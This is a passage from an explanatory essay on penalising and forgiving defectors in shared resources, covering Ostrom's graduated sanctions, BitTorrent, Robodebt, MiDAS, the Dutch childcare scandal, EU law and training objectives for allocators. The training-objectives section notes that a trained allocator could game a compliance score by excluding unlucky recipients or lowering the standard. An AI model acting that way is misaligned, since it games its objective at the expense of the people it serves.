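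*Fairness to contributors* starts from who loses when the system is lenient. In the opening example, an equal split after the defection leaves each of the three contributors with 12.6 fewer units than if the defector got nothing. This gives them a strong complaint against the unwilling farmer. They lose just as much by supporting the farmer hit by hail, but hail could hit any of them next, so they have reason to agree in advance to cover one another's losses. That agreement is harder to defend if the same farm fails every year, because the contributors could then reasonably ask why they, and not the public as a whole, should support it.

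Fairness to contributors does not justify excluding someone who would now comply, because readmitting that person costs the others nothing.

On *restorative* views, the defector should repair the damage and then return to the group. Suppose the unwilling farmer receives a normal share for three rounds but has to return all of it. The farmer gives up the usual 14 units each round, or 42 in total, the same as under a three-round exclusion. But the extra 42 units grow to about 59 in the pool, which more than replaces the 50 or so that it lost through the defection, whereas exclusion repairs none of that loss.

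But the farmer could keep the next 50 units too. With the earlier discount rate of 0.95, the allocator would have to threaten at least seven rounds of exclusion to make repayment the better choice. Repayment would also work badly for the farmer who was unable to contribute, because returning everything for three rounds would leave nothing to live on after a lost harvest. For that farmer, restoration would mean getting a full share, and perhaps more time to pay, so that they could contribute again.

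### The case for punishing

Punishing people who can contribute but don't protects those who can't. In the experiments by Koster and colleagues, most pools collapsed when the allocator imposed no individual penalty. A farmer who has lost a harvest may depend on the pool more than anyone else. The contributors also gave up their own units expecting others to do the same. If the allocator never enforces the rule, they must either keep supporting free riders or defect themselves.

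The best reply is that this justifies penalizing only people who had a choice, and only for long enough to make defection unprofitable, which is much less than permanent exclusion. The successful planner trained by Koster and colleagues also relied mostly on short exclusions. If the allocator cannot tell recipients who won't cooperate from those who can't, a harsh penalty also falls on the people it is supposed to protect.

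### The case for forgiving

An allocator with no information on why a farmer returned nothing can mistakenly give another full share to one who was unwilling, or exclude one who was unable. The first mistake may lose the pool 50 units, but it shows up after one round. Exclusion leaves the second mistake undetected, whereas a second chance can correct it. The excluded farmer bears the whole loss and may fall into a poverty trap, in which case the pool also loses a future contributor.

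The best reply is that recipients who know they will get a second chance will plan around it. If the first failure is always forgiven, each recipient can keep an extra 36 units once. If all four do so in the same round, the pool will be empty, leaving nothing for a second chance.

The allocator could reduce this risk by checking for hardship first, or by offering a smaller share as a test. Offering 10 units instead of 50 puts only a fifth as much at risk, but a farmer who needs 50 units to grow a crop may fail that test too.

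## Records of systems that withhold resources from many people

Some communities have shared water and fishing grounds for generations with penalties that start small and officials who consider why someone broke a rule. File-sharing software has used a similar policy since 2001. Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands used software to impose or target much harsher penalties, and have since had to compensate many people they wrongly accused.

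### Graduated sanctions in irrigation and fishing

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared shared resources that had lasted for generations with others that had failed, and drew eight design principles from those that lasted. One is *graduated sanctions*, under which people who break a rule face a penalty that depends on the seriousness of the offence and the circumstances. The users impose the penalty themselves or appoint officials who answer to them. Penalties ranged from trivial fines to banishment, and first offenders usually received light ones.

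The irrigated land around Valencia in Spain is one of her main examples. In 1435, 84 farmers who drew water from two of its canals met in a monastery to write down their rules on who had rights to water, how they would share it in dry years, who would maintain the canals and what fines offenders would pay. Farmers along a canal take water in order. Each may take what the crops need, but a farmer who isn't ready when the water arrives has to wait for the next round. The next farmers in line are waiting nearby, so they can easily see if someone breaks the rules. Each canal also employs ditch-riders, who patrol it and report offences.

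An accused farmer appears before the Water Tribunal, which meets outside Valencia's cathedral on Thursday mornings. Its members, the elected heads of the canals, question both sides in public, without lawyers, and decide on the spot. The head of the canal involved takes no part in the decision, but the fine follows that canal's rules. In nearby Castellón, fifteenth-century records list hundreds of fines a year, most small. A farmer who paid a small fine could keep irrigating and still had a crop to live on.

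Lobster fishers in Maine use graduated penalties too. The anthropologist James Acheson described in *The Lobster Gangs of Maine* (1988) how fishers from one harbour defend the waters they regard as theirs. When an outsider sets traps there, someone may tie a knot around the buoy or leave the trap's door open. If the outsider carries on, the locals cut the traps loose. The knot does no damage, but the outsider learns from it that somebody is watching. The practice is illegal, though, and no tribunal checks whether the locals' claim to the water is reasonable.

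Ostrom explains that mild penalties can work because most users will follow a rule as long as they believe that most others do. A small fine reminds the offender of the rule and shows everyone else that somebody noticed the breach. A large fine on someone in unusual difficulty may only make that person resentful and less willing to comply later.

One of her cases, from research by Margaret McKean, shows how officials can take such difficulties into account. In the Japanese village of Hirano, people could use the shared land only after an official opening day. Guards confiscated the tools and harvest of anyone who went in early, and usually demanded some money or sake. One year a guard caught about 30 people, including members of leading families, cutting poles to support vegetables they would have lost if they had waited. The guard thought the village head had set the date too late, so the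 offenders made a donation to the village school instead of paying the usual penalty. The donation upheld the rule, but nobody treated them as thieves.

Later reviews broadly support Ostrom's principles. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás examined 91 studies in 2010 and found good evidence for them overall. Jacopo Baggio and colleagues compared 69 irrigation, fishing and forestry cases in 2016. In all three settings, success depended on rules that suited local conditions and kept what people took out in fair proportion to what they put in. Monitoring mattered more for canals and forests than for fish that move around.

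Neither review isolates the effect of graduated sanctions, because communities that use them often have good monitoring and locally made rules as well. Compliance may also lead to mild sanctions rather than result from them, since a community in which nearly everyone complies has little need to be harsh.

### BitTorrent's second chances

In BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that Bram Cohen released in 2001, people downloading the same file send each other the pieces they already have. Upload capacity is the scarce resource, and a free rider downloads without uploading. BitTorrent deals with free riders without anyone asking for their reasons, whereas the guard in Hirano could ask people why they had come early.

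Cohen described the rule, a short formula with no machine learning, in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (2003). Each computer uploads to about four others at a time, mainly those from which it is downloading fastest, and reviews its choice every ten seconds. It doesn't upload to the rest, which Cohen calls "choking". But it gives one upload slot to a computer regardless of what that computer has sent, and moves this slot to another computer every 30 seconds. Cohen compares the free slot to cooperating in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma.

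The free slot prevents the poverty trap that shut players out of the common pool. A newcomer has no pieces to offer, so it could never start under a purely reciprocal rule. BitTorrent's specification makes new arrivals three times as likely to begin in the free slot, which gives them a decent chance of getting a complete piece to trade. A computer that has stopped uploading can also return through the free slot. The others keep no long-term record of its behaviour, and it regains a regular slot once it uploads fast enough.

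Free riders can exploit this generosity. *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap* (2006) describes BitThief, a program by Thomas Locher and colleagues that never uploaded any real data. It collected many free slots by connecting to as many computers as possible, and it downloaded entire files at high speeds even when nobody with a complete copy was uploading. In 2007 Michael Piatek and colleagues tested BitTyrant, a subtler program that uploaded just enough to each computer to keep receiving pieces in return. Its downloads were a median of 70 percent faster. But when all users held back their spare capacity, average performance fell.

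BitTorrent has survived these weaknesses. On Gnutella, an earlier network that did not require reciprocity, Eytan Adar and Bernardo Huberman found in 2000 that nearly 70 percent of users shared no files. But the two networks also differ in other ways. BitTorrent's standard software uploads automatically during a download, so many users may contribute only because they never change the settings.

BitThief gained because it could approach many computers that did not share information about it. A central allocator that can identify its recipients can limit each one to a single trial share per period, which makes second chances harder to exploit. But a BitTorrent trial takes only 30 seconds of one connection, while a farmer may need a whole season's water to show that they would contribute.

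Errors also do less harm in BitTorrent than in a benefits system. Each computer relies on what it has received itself, so a person it wrongly refuses can still download from the others, while a benefit claimant usually has only one agency to turn to.

### Robodebt

Australia's government ran the Robodebt scheme from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Its software used a simple rule, not machine learning. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how the software spread a person's income from tax records evenly over a period and compared the resulting fortnightly figure with what the person had reported. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who did not provide enough information owed a debt by default.

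Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job, claimed benefits for 13 fortnights and correctly reported no income. Averaging gives this person A$1,000 in every fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. An expert for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme pointed out in Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

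The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It deducted money from later benefits, seized tax refunds and took money from bank accounts.

Officials had plenty of warning. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers doubted that averaging was lawful. Tribunals then repeatedly rejected debts based on it. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. But even after people won their cases, the government kept using the formula on everyone else. It stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, the month victims began a class action. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concluded that averaging had not produced accurate results.

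The victims first settled for about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, which supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered for it. After the company that funded the lawsuit takes its share, the compensation comes to roughly A$3,500 each.

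Claimants can choose a quick fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 or have their losses assessed individually. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. The Department of Social Services expects the first payments before the end of 2026 (*Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*). The court's timetable runs until July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme stopped.

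### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made almost the same mistake over shorter periods. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software spread a claimant's income for a quarter evenly across every week. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then claimed benefits would seem to have earned about $460 in each week on benefits.

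MiDAS went further than Robodebt because it also classified people as having lied. When it found a discrepancy, it automatically sent out a questionnaire and then applied logic trees, which are fixed sequences of tests written by people. According to a 2023 appeal ruling published by FindLaw, the software treated unreturned questionnaires and certain multiple-choice answers as fraud. A claimant who had moved and never saw the questions could be found guilty for not answering.

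The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, so someone accused of wrongly collecting $2,000 in benefits could owe $10,000, including repayment. Government Technology reports that the agency also took money from wages and tax refunds. It made many of these accusations without human review until August 2015.

MiDAS had by then flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. State officials later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). But in a review of about 28,000 others, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed only 47.5 percent of those it had checked that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017). The agency eventually put the number of wrongly accused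 people at about 40,000.

Appeals had exposed the problem earlier. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor reported in 2016 that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8 percent of appeals. The auditor also found that the agency had not properly notified many of the accused, who therefore missed the deadline to appeal. People who appeal are more likely to be innocent than people who don't, so the 8 percent figure doesn't measure how often MiDAS was wrong, but it was a clear reason to stop and check.

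In January 2024 a court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement, but just over 3,000 people will share it, according to Pitt Law's *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*. One reason the number is so low is that Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that victims had to sue within six months of the state seizing their money, according to the AI Incident Database. In 2023 a federal appeals court sharply criticised MiDAS but ruled that the agency's leaders did not have to face a jury, as Ferguson (2023) reported in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*.

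### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal involved machine learning, but the law caused much of the harm. Parents received an allowance towards the cost of childcare and had to show that they qualified. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model that the tax authority introduced in 2013 to score applications for risk of error or fraud. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications without knowing why they had scored highly. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) also lists dual nationality among the risk factors and reports that the authorities accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

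A high score only started an investigation. Parents lost so much money because officials and courts treated the allowance as all or nothing. A family that had received €10,000 but could not prove it had paid the last €200 of its own share of the childcare costs could have to repay the entire €10,000. Under this rule, even a perfectly accurate model would have led to unjust penalties, because it would have found thousands of small mistakes.

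The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, found that the law had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes. It also found that the administrative courts had known how devastating the results were and had failed to protect people. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament spent years drawing attention to the cases, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

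By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the authorities had recognised 43,753 as victims. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) gives an average award of about €40,400 and a minimum of €30,000. The Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, published an estimate of €11.6 billion for the whole recovery operation. That is about €265,000 per recognised parent, although the money also pays for children, former partners, debt relief and administration.

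Compensation is still far from complete. More than 20,000 parents had applied for additional damages by June 2026, and the government wants to settle all claims by the end of 2027. In September, a foundation that handles many of these claims was completing about 300 a month but needed to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

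The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the recovery operation had paid compensation to at least 20,000 parents who were not entitled to it. The responsible state secretary called the report incorrect and incomplete in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). Postal records show that the tax authority sent a standard letter, but not whether or how a parent replied. Checking would mean reassessing every case, which she refused to do because parents had been promised certainty. The same poor records can therefore make it hard both to justify a penalty and to establish who deserves compensation for one.

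### Why most of the people penalised can be innocent

Even a fairly accurate system can flag mostly innocent people when defectors are rare. Suppose an allocator has 1,000,000 recipients, of whom 2 percent are defectors. It detects 90 percent of the defectors and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It then flags 18,000 of the 20,000 defectors, but also 49,000 of the 980,000 compliant recipients. If it penalises everyone it flags, 73 percent of those penalised are innocent (49,000 out of 67,000).

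The table shows what happens when one of these figures changes.

| Defectors | Detection rate | False positive rate | Defectors flagged | Compliant recipients flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 90 percent | 5 percent | 18,000 | 49,000 | 73 percent |
| 2 percent | 100 percent | 5 percent | 20,000 | 49,000 | 71 percent |
| 2 percent | 90 percent | 1 percent | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35 percent |
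| 2 percent | 90 percent | 0.2 percent | 18,000 | 1,960 | 10 percent |
| 20 percent | 90 percent | 5 percent | 180,000 | 40,000 | 18 percent |
| 0.4 percent | 90 percent | 5 percent | 3,600 | 49,800 | 93 percent |

Catching every defector barely lowers the share of accused people who are innocent, because the false accusations come from the much larger compliant group. To bring that share down to a tenth, the allocator has to cut its false positive rate from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent. The last row matches the 93 percent in Michigan's first review, although nobody knows whether rare fraud or a poor test explains more of that figure.

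The table also shows why a system that worked in a pilot can fail when an agency extends it to everyone. If the pilot covers a suspicious group in which 20 percent are defectors, more than four in five accusations are correct. At the same error rates, most accusations are false in a population where 2 percent are defectors.

A second check can clear most of the innocent people if it has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently. It would confirm 16,200 of the 18,000 flagged defectors and only 2,450 of the 49,000 flagged innocent people. The innocent share of those flagged would fall from 73 to 13 percent, though 1,800 more defectors would escape. But a reviewer who looks at the same averaged income will make the same mistakes as the software, and may clear hardly anyone.

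The harm also depends on what happens to people who are flagged. If the allocator sends 67,000 people a simple question and keeps paying them, 49,000 innocent people lose a few minutes. If it stops their payments first, they may lose their rent money before anyone looks at their answers.

### Errors that repeat and spread

A formula makes the same mistake in every similar case, whereas a tired caseworker's mistakes will affect different people, and a colleague may notice them. With Robodebt and MiDAS, the risk of a mistake was greatest for people whose earnings varied, who are also more likely than people with steady jobs to need benefits.

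Who gets falsely accused over time depends on whether an allocator's errors are random or repeated. If it checks everyone once a year and wrongly flags a random 5 percent of compliant recipients each time, about 40 percent of compliant recipients will be falsely accused at least once within ten years. If the errors come from a fixed formula and people's circumstances stay the same, it will falsely accuse the same 5 percent every year. An allocator that increases penalties for repeat defectors will then treat those people as the worst offenders.

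Sharing a model among several allocators has a similar effect. Suppose five agencies each wrongly exclude 5 percent of the 980,000 compliant recipients. If their errors are independent, about 23 percent of these people lose at least one benefit, but the chance of losing all five is less than one in three million. If all five agencies use the same model and data, they exclude the same 5 percent, so 49,000 people lose all five benefits. A person who loses only one benefit can usually live on the other four.

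Agencies may make the same errors even when they use different software. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that models trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same people.

Blacklists spread errors in a similar way. The Dutch tax authority kept a list of about 270,000 people with possible links to fraud, and the country's data protection authority fined it €3.7 million in 2022 for running the list unlawfully. The parliamentary inquiry concluded that sharing unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores had made the harm worse. A warning often loses its context when it passes to another agency. An official who wrote "check this person's address" may have meant little by it, but the next agency may see only that the person is on a fraud list. Any correction also has to reach everyone who has copied the entry.

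### Penalties that cause the next default

A penalty can leave people unable to follow the rule they supposedly broke. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a mother whom the tax office wrongly accused of fraud. The office stopped all her benefits and ordered the couple to repay €1,500 a month, more than she earned. When they fell behind, penalties increased the debt from €30,000 to €170,000. Their payment record alone would have shown a family that repeatedly failed to pay, although the tax office had caused those failures.

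The allocator can then spread the shortage to a family's other benefits. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports a November 2026 ruling by a court in The Hague on another family. Over eight years, the state reclaimed childcare allowance from the mother and deducted much of it from her housing, healthcare and child benefits. The court described a snowball effect that left the family in serious financial distress. It held the state liable to her children as well as to her, because officials could have foreseen the damage and had not considered the children's interests enough. It stressed that the case was exceptional and that the ruling did not extend to all victims' children.

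Machine learning can add another feedback loop. Suppose two groups of recipients break the rules equally often, but the allocator checks one group twice as often. It will find twice as many defectors there, and a model trained on those findings will rate that group as twice as risky and recommend still more checks. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Danielle Ensign and colleagues, shows that a model can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates, because its data include only the crimes that officers find. If false accusations also count as confirmed cases, the allocator's mistakes become training data that reinforce its earlier judgments.

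### Gaming the measure

Defectors who learn what an allocator measures can change that measurement without contributing more. Some BitTorrent communities require members to upload in proportion to what they download, but rely on each member's own software to report the totals. Locher and colleagues found that BitThief could report uploads it had never made. BitTorrent's basic rule is harder to cheat in this way because each computer counts the data it receives.

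Certain multiple-choice answers in MiDAS led to a fraud finding, so the system could miss dishonest claimants who knew which answers to avoid and flag honest people who found the questions confusing. If half of the defectors who would have been caught in the base-rate example learn to avoid detection, the allocator flags 9,000 defectors and still flags 49,000 innocent people. The innocent share of those flagged rises from 73 to 84 percent, so a harsher penalty would mostly hurt people who had not cheated.

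The operator may also benefit from misleading numbers. Australia's government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures that included Robodebt. The Dutch inquiry found that agencies counted on recovered money to justify spending on fraud control, which encouraged them to look for fraud even where there was none. If an agency measures success by the number or value of its penalties, it counts a false accusation that nobody appeals as a defector caught.

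### When an agency checks too little

During the Great Recession, before MiDAS existed, Michigan's unemployment office had the opposite problem and missed overpayments and fraud that cost an estimated $260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). Losses this large are a reason to check claims more carefully, even though MiDAS checked them badly.

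The losses during the COVID-19 pandemic were far larger. Claims surged, and lawmakers from both parties urged the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency to pay people quickly, according to the agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023). The agency hired thousands of people without proper background checks, WKAR reported in *State audit finds unemployment agency practices made it vulnerable to fraud* (2022). MiDAS could not impose fraud penalties for many offences specific to the emergency programmes, such as submitting false documents, according to the agency (2023). The consulting firm Deloitte estimated in late 2021 that Michigan might have lost up to $8.5 billion to fraud, most of it federal money.

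In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, estimated that fraud accounted for $100 billion to $135 billion of the unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 percent of the total. One emergency programme at first let applicants certify their own eligibility without proof of earlier earnings.

Harsher penalties would not have prevented much of this. Many of the thieves used other people's identities, so the agency could not find them. A quadruple fine would have gone to the person whose name they had used. Checking identities before paying would have protected the money without punishing anyone, but it would have delayed some genuine claims at a time when many people had lost their only income.

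Not all the people who received too much were defectors in any ordinary sense. Michigan's auditor found that the state's unemployment agency had improperly paid $3.9 billion to about 347,000 ineligible people, but blamed the agency rather than the claimants. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan doled out $3.9 billion improper unemployment payments, audit says* reports that the agency had used the wrong eligibility criteria. The agency then warned more than 648,000 claimants that they might have to repay their benefits, but the state granted waivers after a public backlash.

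In a separate lawsuit, other claimants complained that the agency had ordered them to repay benefits before establishing whether they had appealed in time (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement*, 2024). A judge gave final approval to a $55 million settlement in May 2025 (Ferguson, *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal*, 2025).

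## Writing and training an allocation rule

Badly written rules caused much of the harm in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, so an operator should settle the details of its rule before the allocator starts work. Even an operator that plans to train the allocator needs to do this, because training requires a definition of success.

### The parts of a complete rule

Suppose 20 university labs share a computing cluster. Every week the allocator gives each lab 1,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), and in return each lab owes the others 400 hours on its own GPUs. The labs therefore supply 8,000 of the 20,000 hours in the pool, and the university's machines supply the rest. The figures are invented, but a real rule would need a setting for every line of this table.

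| Part of the rule | Setting for the cluster |
|---|---|
| Amount owed | 400 hours a week, reduced in proportion if some of the lab's machines are out of order |
| Measurement window | Four weeks |
| Defection | A shortfall of more than 160 hours, a tenth of what a lab owes in four weeks; smaller shortfalls carry over |
| Evidence | Two logs from separate software agree, and a member of staff confirms the finding |
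| Notice | The lab sees both logs and has ten days to reply, on a full share |
| Penalty | The lab loses 1.25 times the missing hours for a first defection, 1.5 times for a second within a year, and twice for any further one |
| Floor | No lab's share falls below 500 hours a week |
| Way back | The full share returns automatically once the lab has lost those hours; each extra hour it lends cancels one hour of the penalty |
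| Expiry | The allocator deletes the defection after 12 months without another |
| Appeal | A second member of staff decides within 14 days, and the penalty waits; if the lab wins, the operator corrects every copy of the record |

The four-week window lets a lab use all its machines for an urgent experiment and make up the hours later. Smaller shortfalls carry over because otherwise every lab could keep 160 hours in each window without penalty, and the pool could lose up to 4 percent of its hours.

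The floor is higher than the 400 hours a lab owes. A penalised lab therefore still gains from staying in the pool, and can show that it has started lending again. If the floor were 200 hours, the lab would give more than it received and would be better off leaving.

The first penalty makes cheating unprofitable only if the operator catches at least 80 percent of defections (1 ÷ 1.25). An operator that catches half would have to take away more than twice the missing hours.

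This rule is stricter than it may look, because a lab that could have lent its hours but didn't loses more hours than it kept. The allocator therefore forgives the lab's old record but still collects the hours it owes. It is lenient towards labs with small shortfalls or failed machines.

### Three labs with the same record

Three labs each appear to have lent 400 of the 1,600 hours due over four weeks. An allocator that used only this figure would take 1,500 hours from each lab.

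Lab A cheated by filling its machines with jobs that did nothing, so that nobody else could use them. Both logs show the same 1,200 missing hours, and a member of staff confirms this. Lab A's allocation drops to 500 hours a week for three weeks, then returns to 1,000. It loses 1,500 hours after keeping 1,200, so it ends up 300 hours worse off than if it had complied. If it defected by the same amount again within the year, it would lose 1,800 hours. Lab A's reply may still be useful to the operator. If the lab held on to its machines because urgent jobs wait too long in the queue, as happened at Ai2, the queue needs fixing too.

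Lab B lent all 1,600 hours, but a software update stopped one log from recording them after the first week. The other log, which comes from the borrowers' jobs, has the right figure. Because the logs don't match, Lab B keeps its full share while staff look for the fault and check every other lab with the same update. If both logs had relied on the updated software, they would have shown the same wrong number, and Lab B would have needed to win an appeal.

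Lab C's cooling system failed after the first week and shut down all its machines. The lab owed 400 hours for that week and nothing for the next three, so it has no shortfall. The pool loses 1,200 hours, or 1.5 percent of its supply over the four weeks. A lab would gain little by faking a breakdown, because machines that are switched off do no work for their owner either, and electricity readings can show whether they are off. If the breakdown lasts for months, the university should decide openly whether to repair the machines or keep supporting the lab, because the other labs did not agree to an unlimited subsidy.

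### Legal limits in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of social scoring since 2 February 2025. AI systems may not evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the resulting score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give examples of prohibited scoring. In one, a welfare agency estimates fraud risk from a spouse's nationality or from behaviour on social platforms. The agency may still check for fraud with lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit. In another, a town withdraws benefits from residents it considers untrustworthy, partly because they returned library books late. Singling people out for extra inspections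 can itself count as unfavourable treatment. Adding a human reviewer does not make such a score legal if the score still plays a large enough part in the decision.

The ban mostly doesn't cover companies and other legal entities, but it can apply to groups of people, such as a lab. The cluster's rule should comply because it uses only data about the cluster and keeps the penalty close in size to the missing hours. The rule would be harder to defend if the university also used the defection record to decide promotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported in March 2026 that no authority had yet announced any enforcement of the ban.

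The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The rules cover risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. Public authorities must also assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

These rules are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Act also excludes software that only applies rules written entirely by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula.

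The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, can apply to a simple formula too. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision, and laws that authorise it with suitable safeguards. A benefit cut would normally be serious enough. Losing a few GPU-hours probably would not be, though three weeks at half share might matter to a student finishing a thesis.

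Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice make Article 22 harder to avoid. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. Having an official who approves nearly every penalty the software proposes may therefore do little to keep a system outside Article 22. In a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind such a decision, including the procedures and principles used. This information is fairly easy to provide for a published rule like the cluster's but difficult to provide for a neural network.

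Article 22 may change. Steptoe's *The European Commission Published Its Proposed Reform of the EU Data Protection* describes a November 2025 proposal that would significantly change the EU's approach to automated decisions. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that governments were still negotiating the text in May 2026, so operators should check the proposal's status before relying on the wording above.

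### What each training objective rewards

An operator may prefer to train an allocator, as Koster and colleagues did with their virtual players. The training objective then affects how the allocator treats defectors, even if the objective doesn't mention them.

Suppose the common pool from the opening example is full. A recipient who once defected would now return 72 percent, like the other three. If the allocator permanently excludes that person, the other three each get 66.7 units and keep 18.7. If it readmits the person, each of the four gets 50 and keeps 14.

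| Objective | Permanent exclusion | Readmission | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total surplus per round | 56 | 56 | Neither |
| Total surplus × (1 − Gini coefficient) | 42 | 56 | Readmission |
| Votes, if people vote for what pays them more | 3 | 1 | Exclusion |
| Compliance among those who get a share | 100 percent | 100 percent | Neither |

A small change breaks the ties. If the readmitted recipient defects again in one round out of 20, average compliance falls to 98.75 percent, and an allocator trained only on compliance will learn to exclude that recipient. It could also raise its score by excluding people who are likely to have bad luck or, if it controls the standard, by lowering it. Readmission scores higher on total surplus if the resource grows faster with more contributors, as it does in the model by Oin and colleagues.

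Rewarding an allocator for equality protects people whose harvests fail, but it also makes the allocator less likely to penalise cheats, since any penalty increases inequality. The AI Economist, a simulated tax planner that Tacchetti and colleagues review, was trained to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. It set taxes, so it does not show how an allocator with this objective would treat people who break a contribution rule.

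Relying on votes carries a different risk, because defectors are usually a minority and the others may gain by excluding them for longer than deterrence requires. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that simple majority rule can override legitimate minority interests. The vote-winning planner's short penalties do not rule out this risk, because the planner had no memory.

An operator can limit all these risks by fixing each recipient's minimum share, the longest penalty and the standard of evidence outside the training objective. The allocator can then learn how to divide what remains, but it cannot reduce anyone's share below that minimum to raise its score.

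### An early agent that retaliates and forgives

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built one of the first deep-learning agents with the properties Axelrod valued in tit-for-tat. Their agent starts by cooperating, retaliates against defection and then tries to cooperate again. In a video game, no action is labelled as defection, so the agent has to work out from the consequences whether its partner has defected.

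In training, the agent learns a cooperative strategy, which maximises both players' combined points, and a selfish one, which maximises its own. It starts each game with the cooperative strategy. Whenever its partner makes a move that differs from the cooperative move, the agent simulates how the game would continue after each. The difference in the partner's expected points is the partner's gain from deviating, which the agent adds to a running total.

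Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for a limited number of turns, chosen so that the partner loses more than a set multiple of the total. Then it resets the total to zero and cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime. A tit-for-tat player would wait for the partner to cooperate first.

The cluster's rule has the same structure, with its running shortfall, threshold of 160 hours and penalty of 1.25 times the missing hours. Raising the threshold leaves more room for measurement error but also for cheating. A higher multiple deters cheating more, but it also increases the penalty for anyone flagged by mistake.

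Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in Coins, a game in which two players each earn a point for every coin they pick up. If a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. The table shows average points per game.

| Strategy | Playing against a copy of itself | Loss to a defector, compared with defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
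|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent | 63 | 16 | +33 |

Only their agent made cooperation the more profitable choice for its partner. The grim trigger did no better than permanent defection because it treated any unexpected move as a defection, even a harmless one. An allocator could make the same mistake by penalising a lab that lent all its hours at unusual times.

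In a further test, new agents trained against this one learned to cooperate, while those trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. But a partner that always defects can exploit the agent again after every penalty. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising the multiple each time, as the cluster's rule does. Their agent also had only one partner and could see every move, so the results are weak evidence about an allocator with many recipients and unreliable records.

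### Learning when to reward and when to punish

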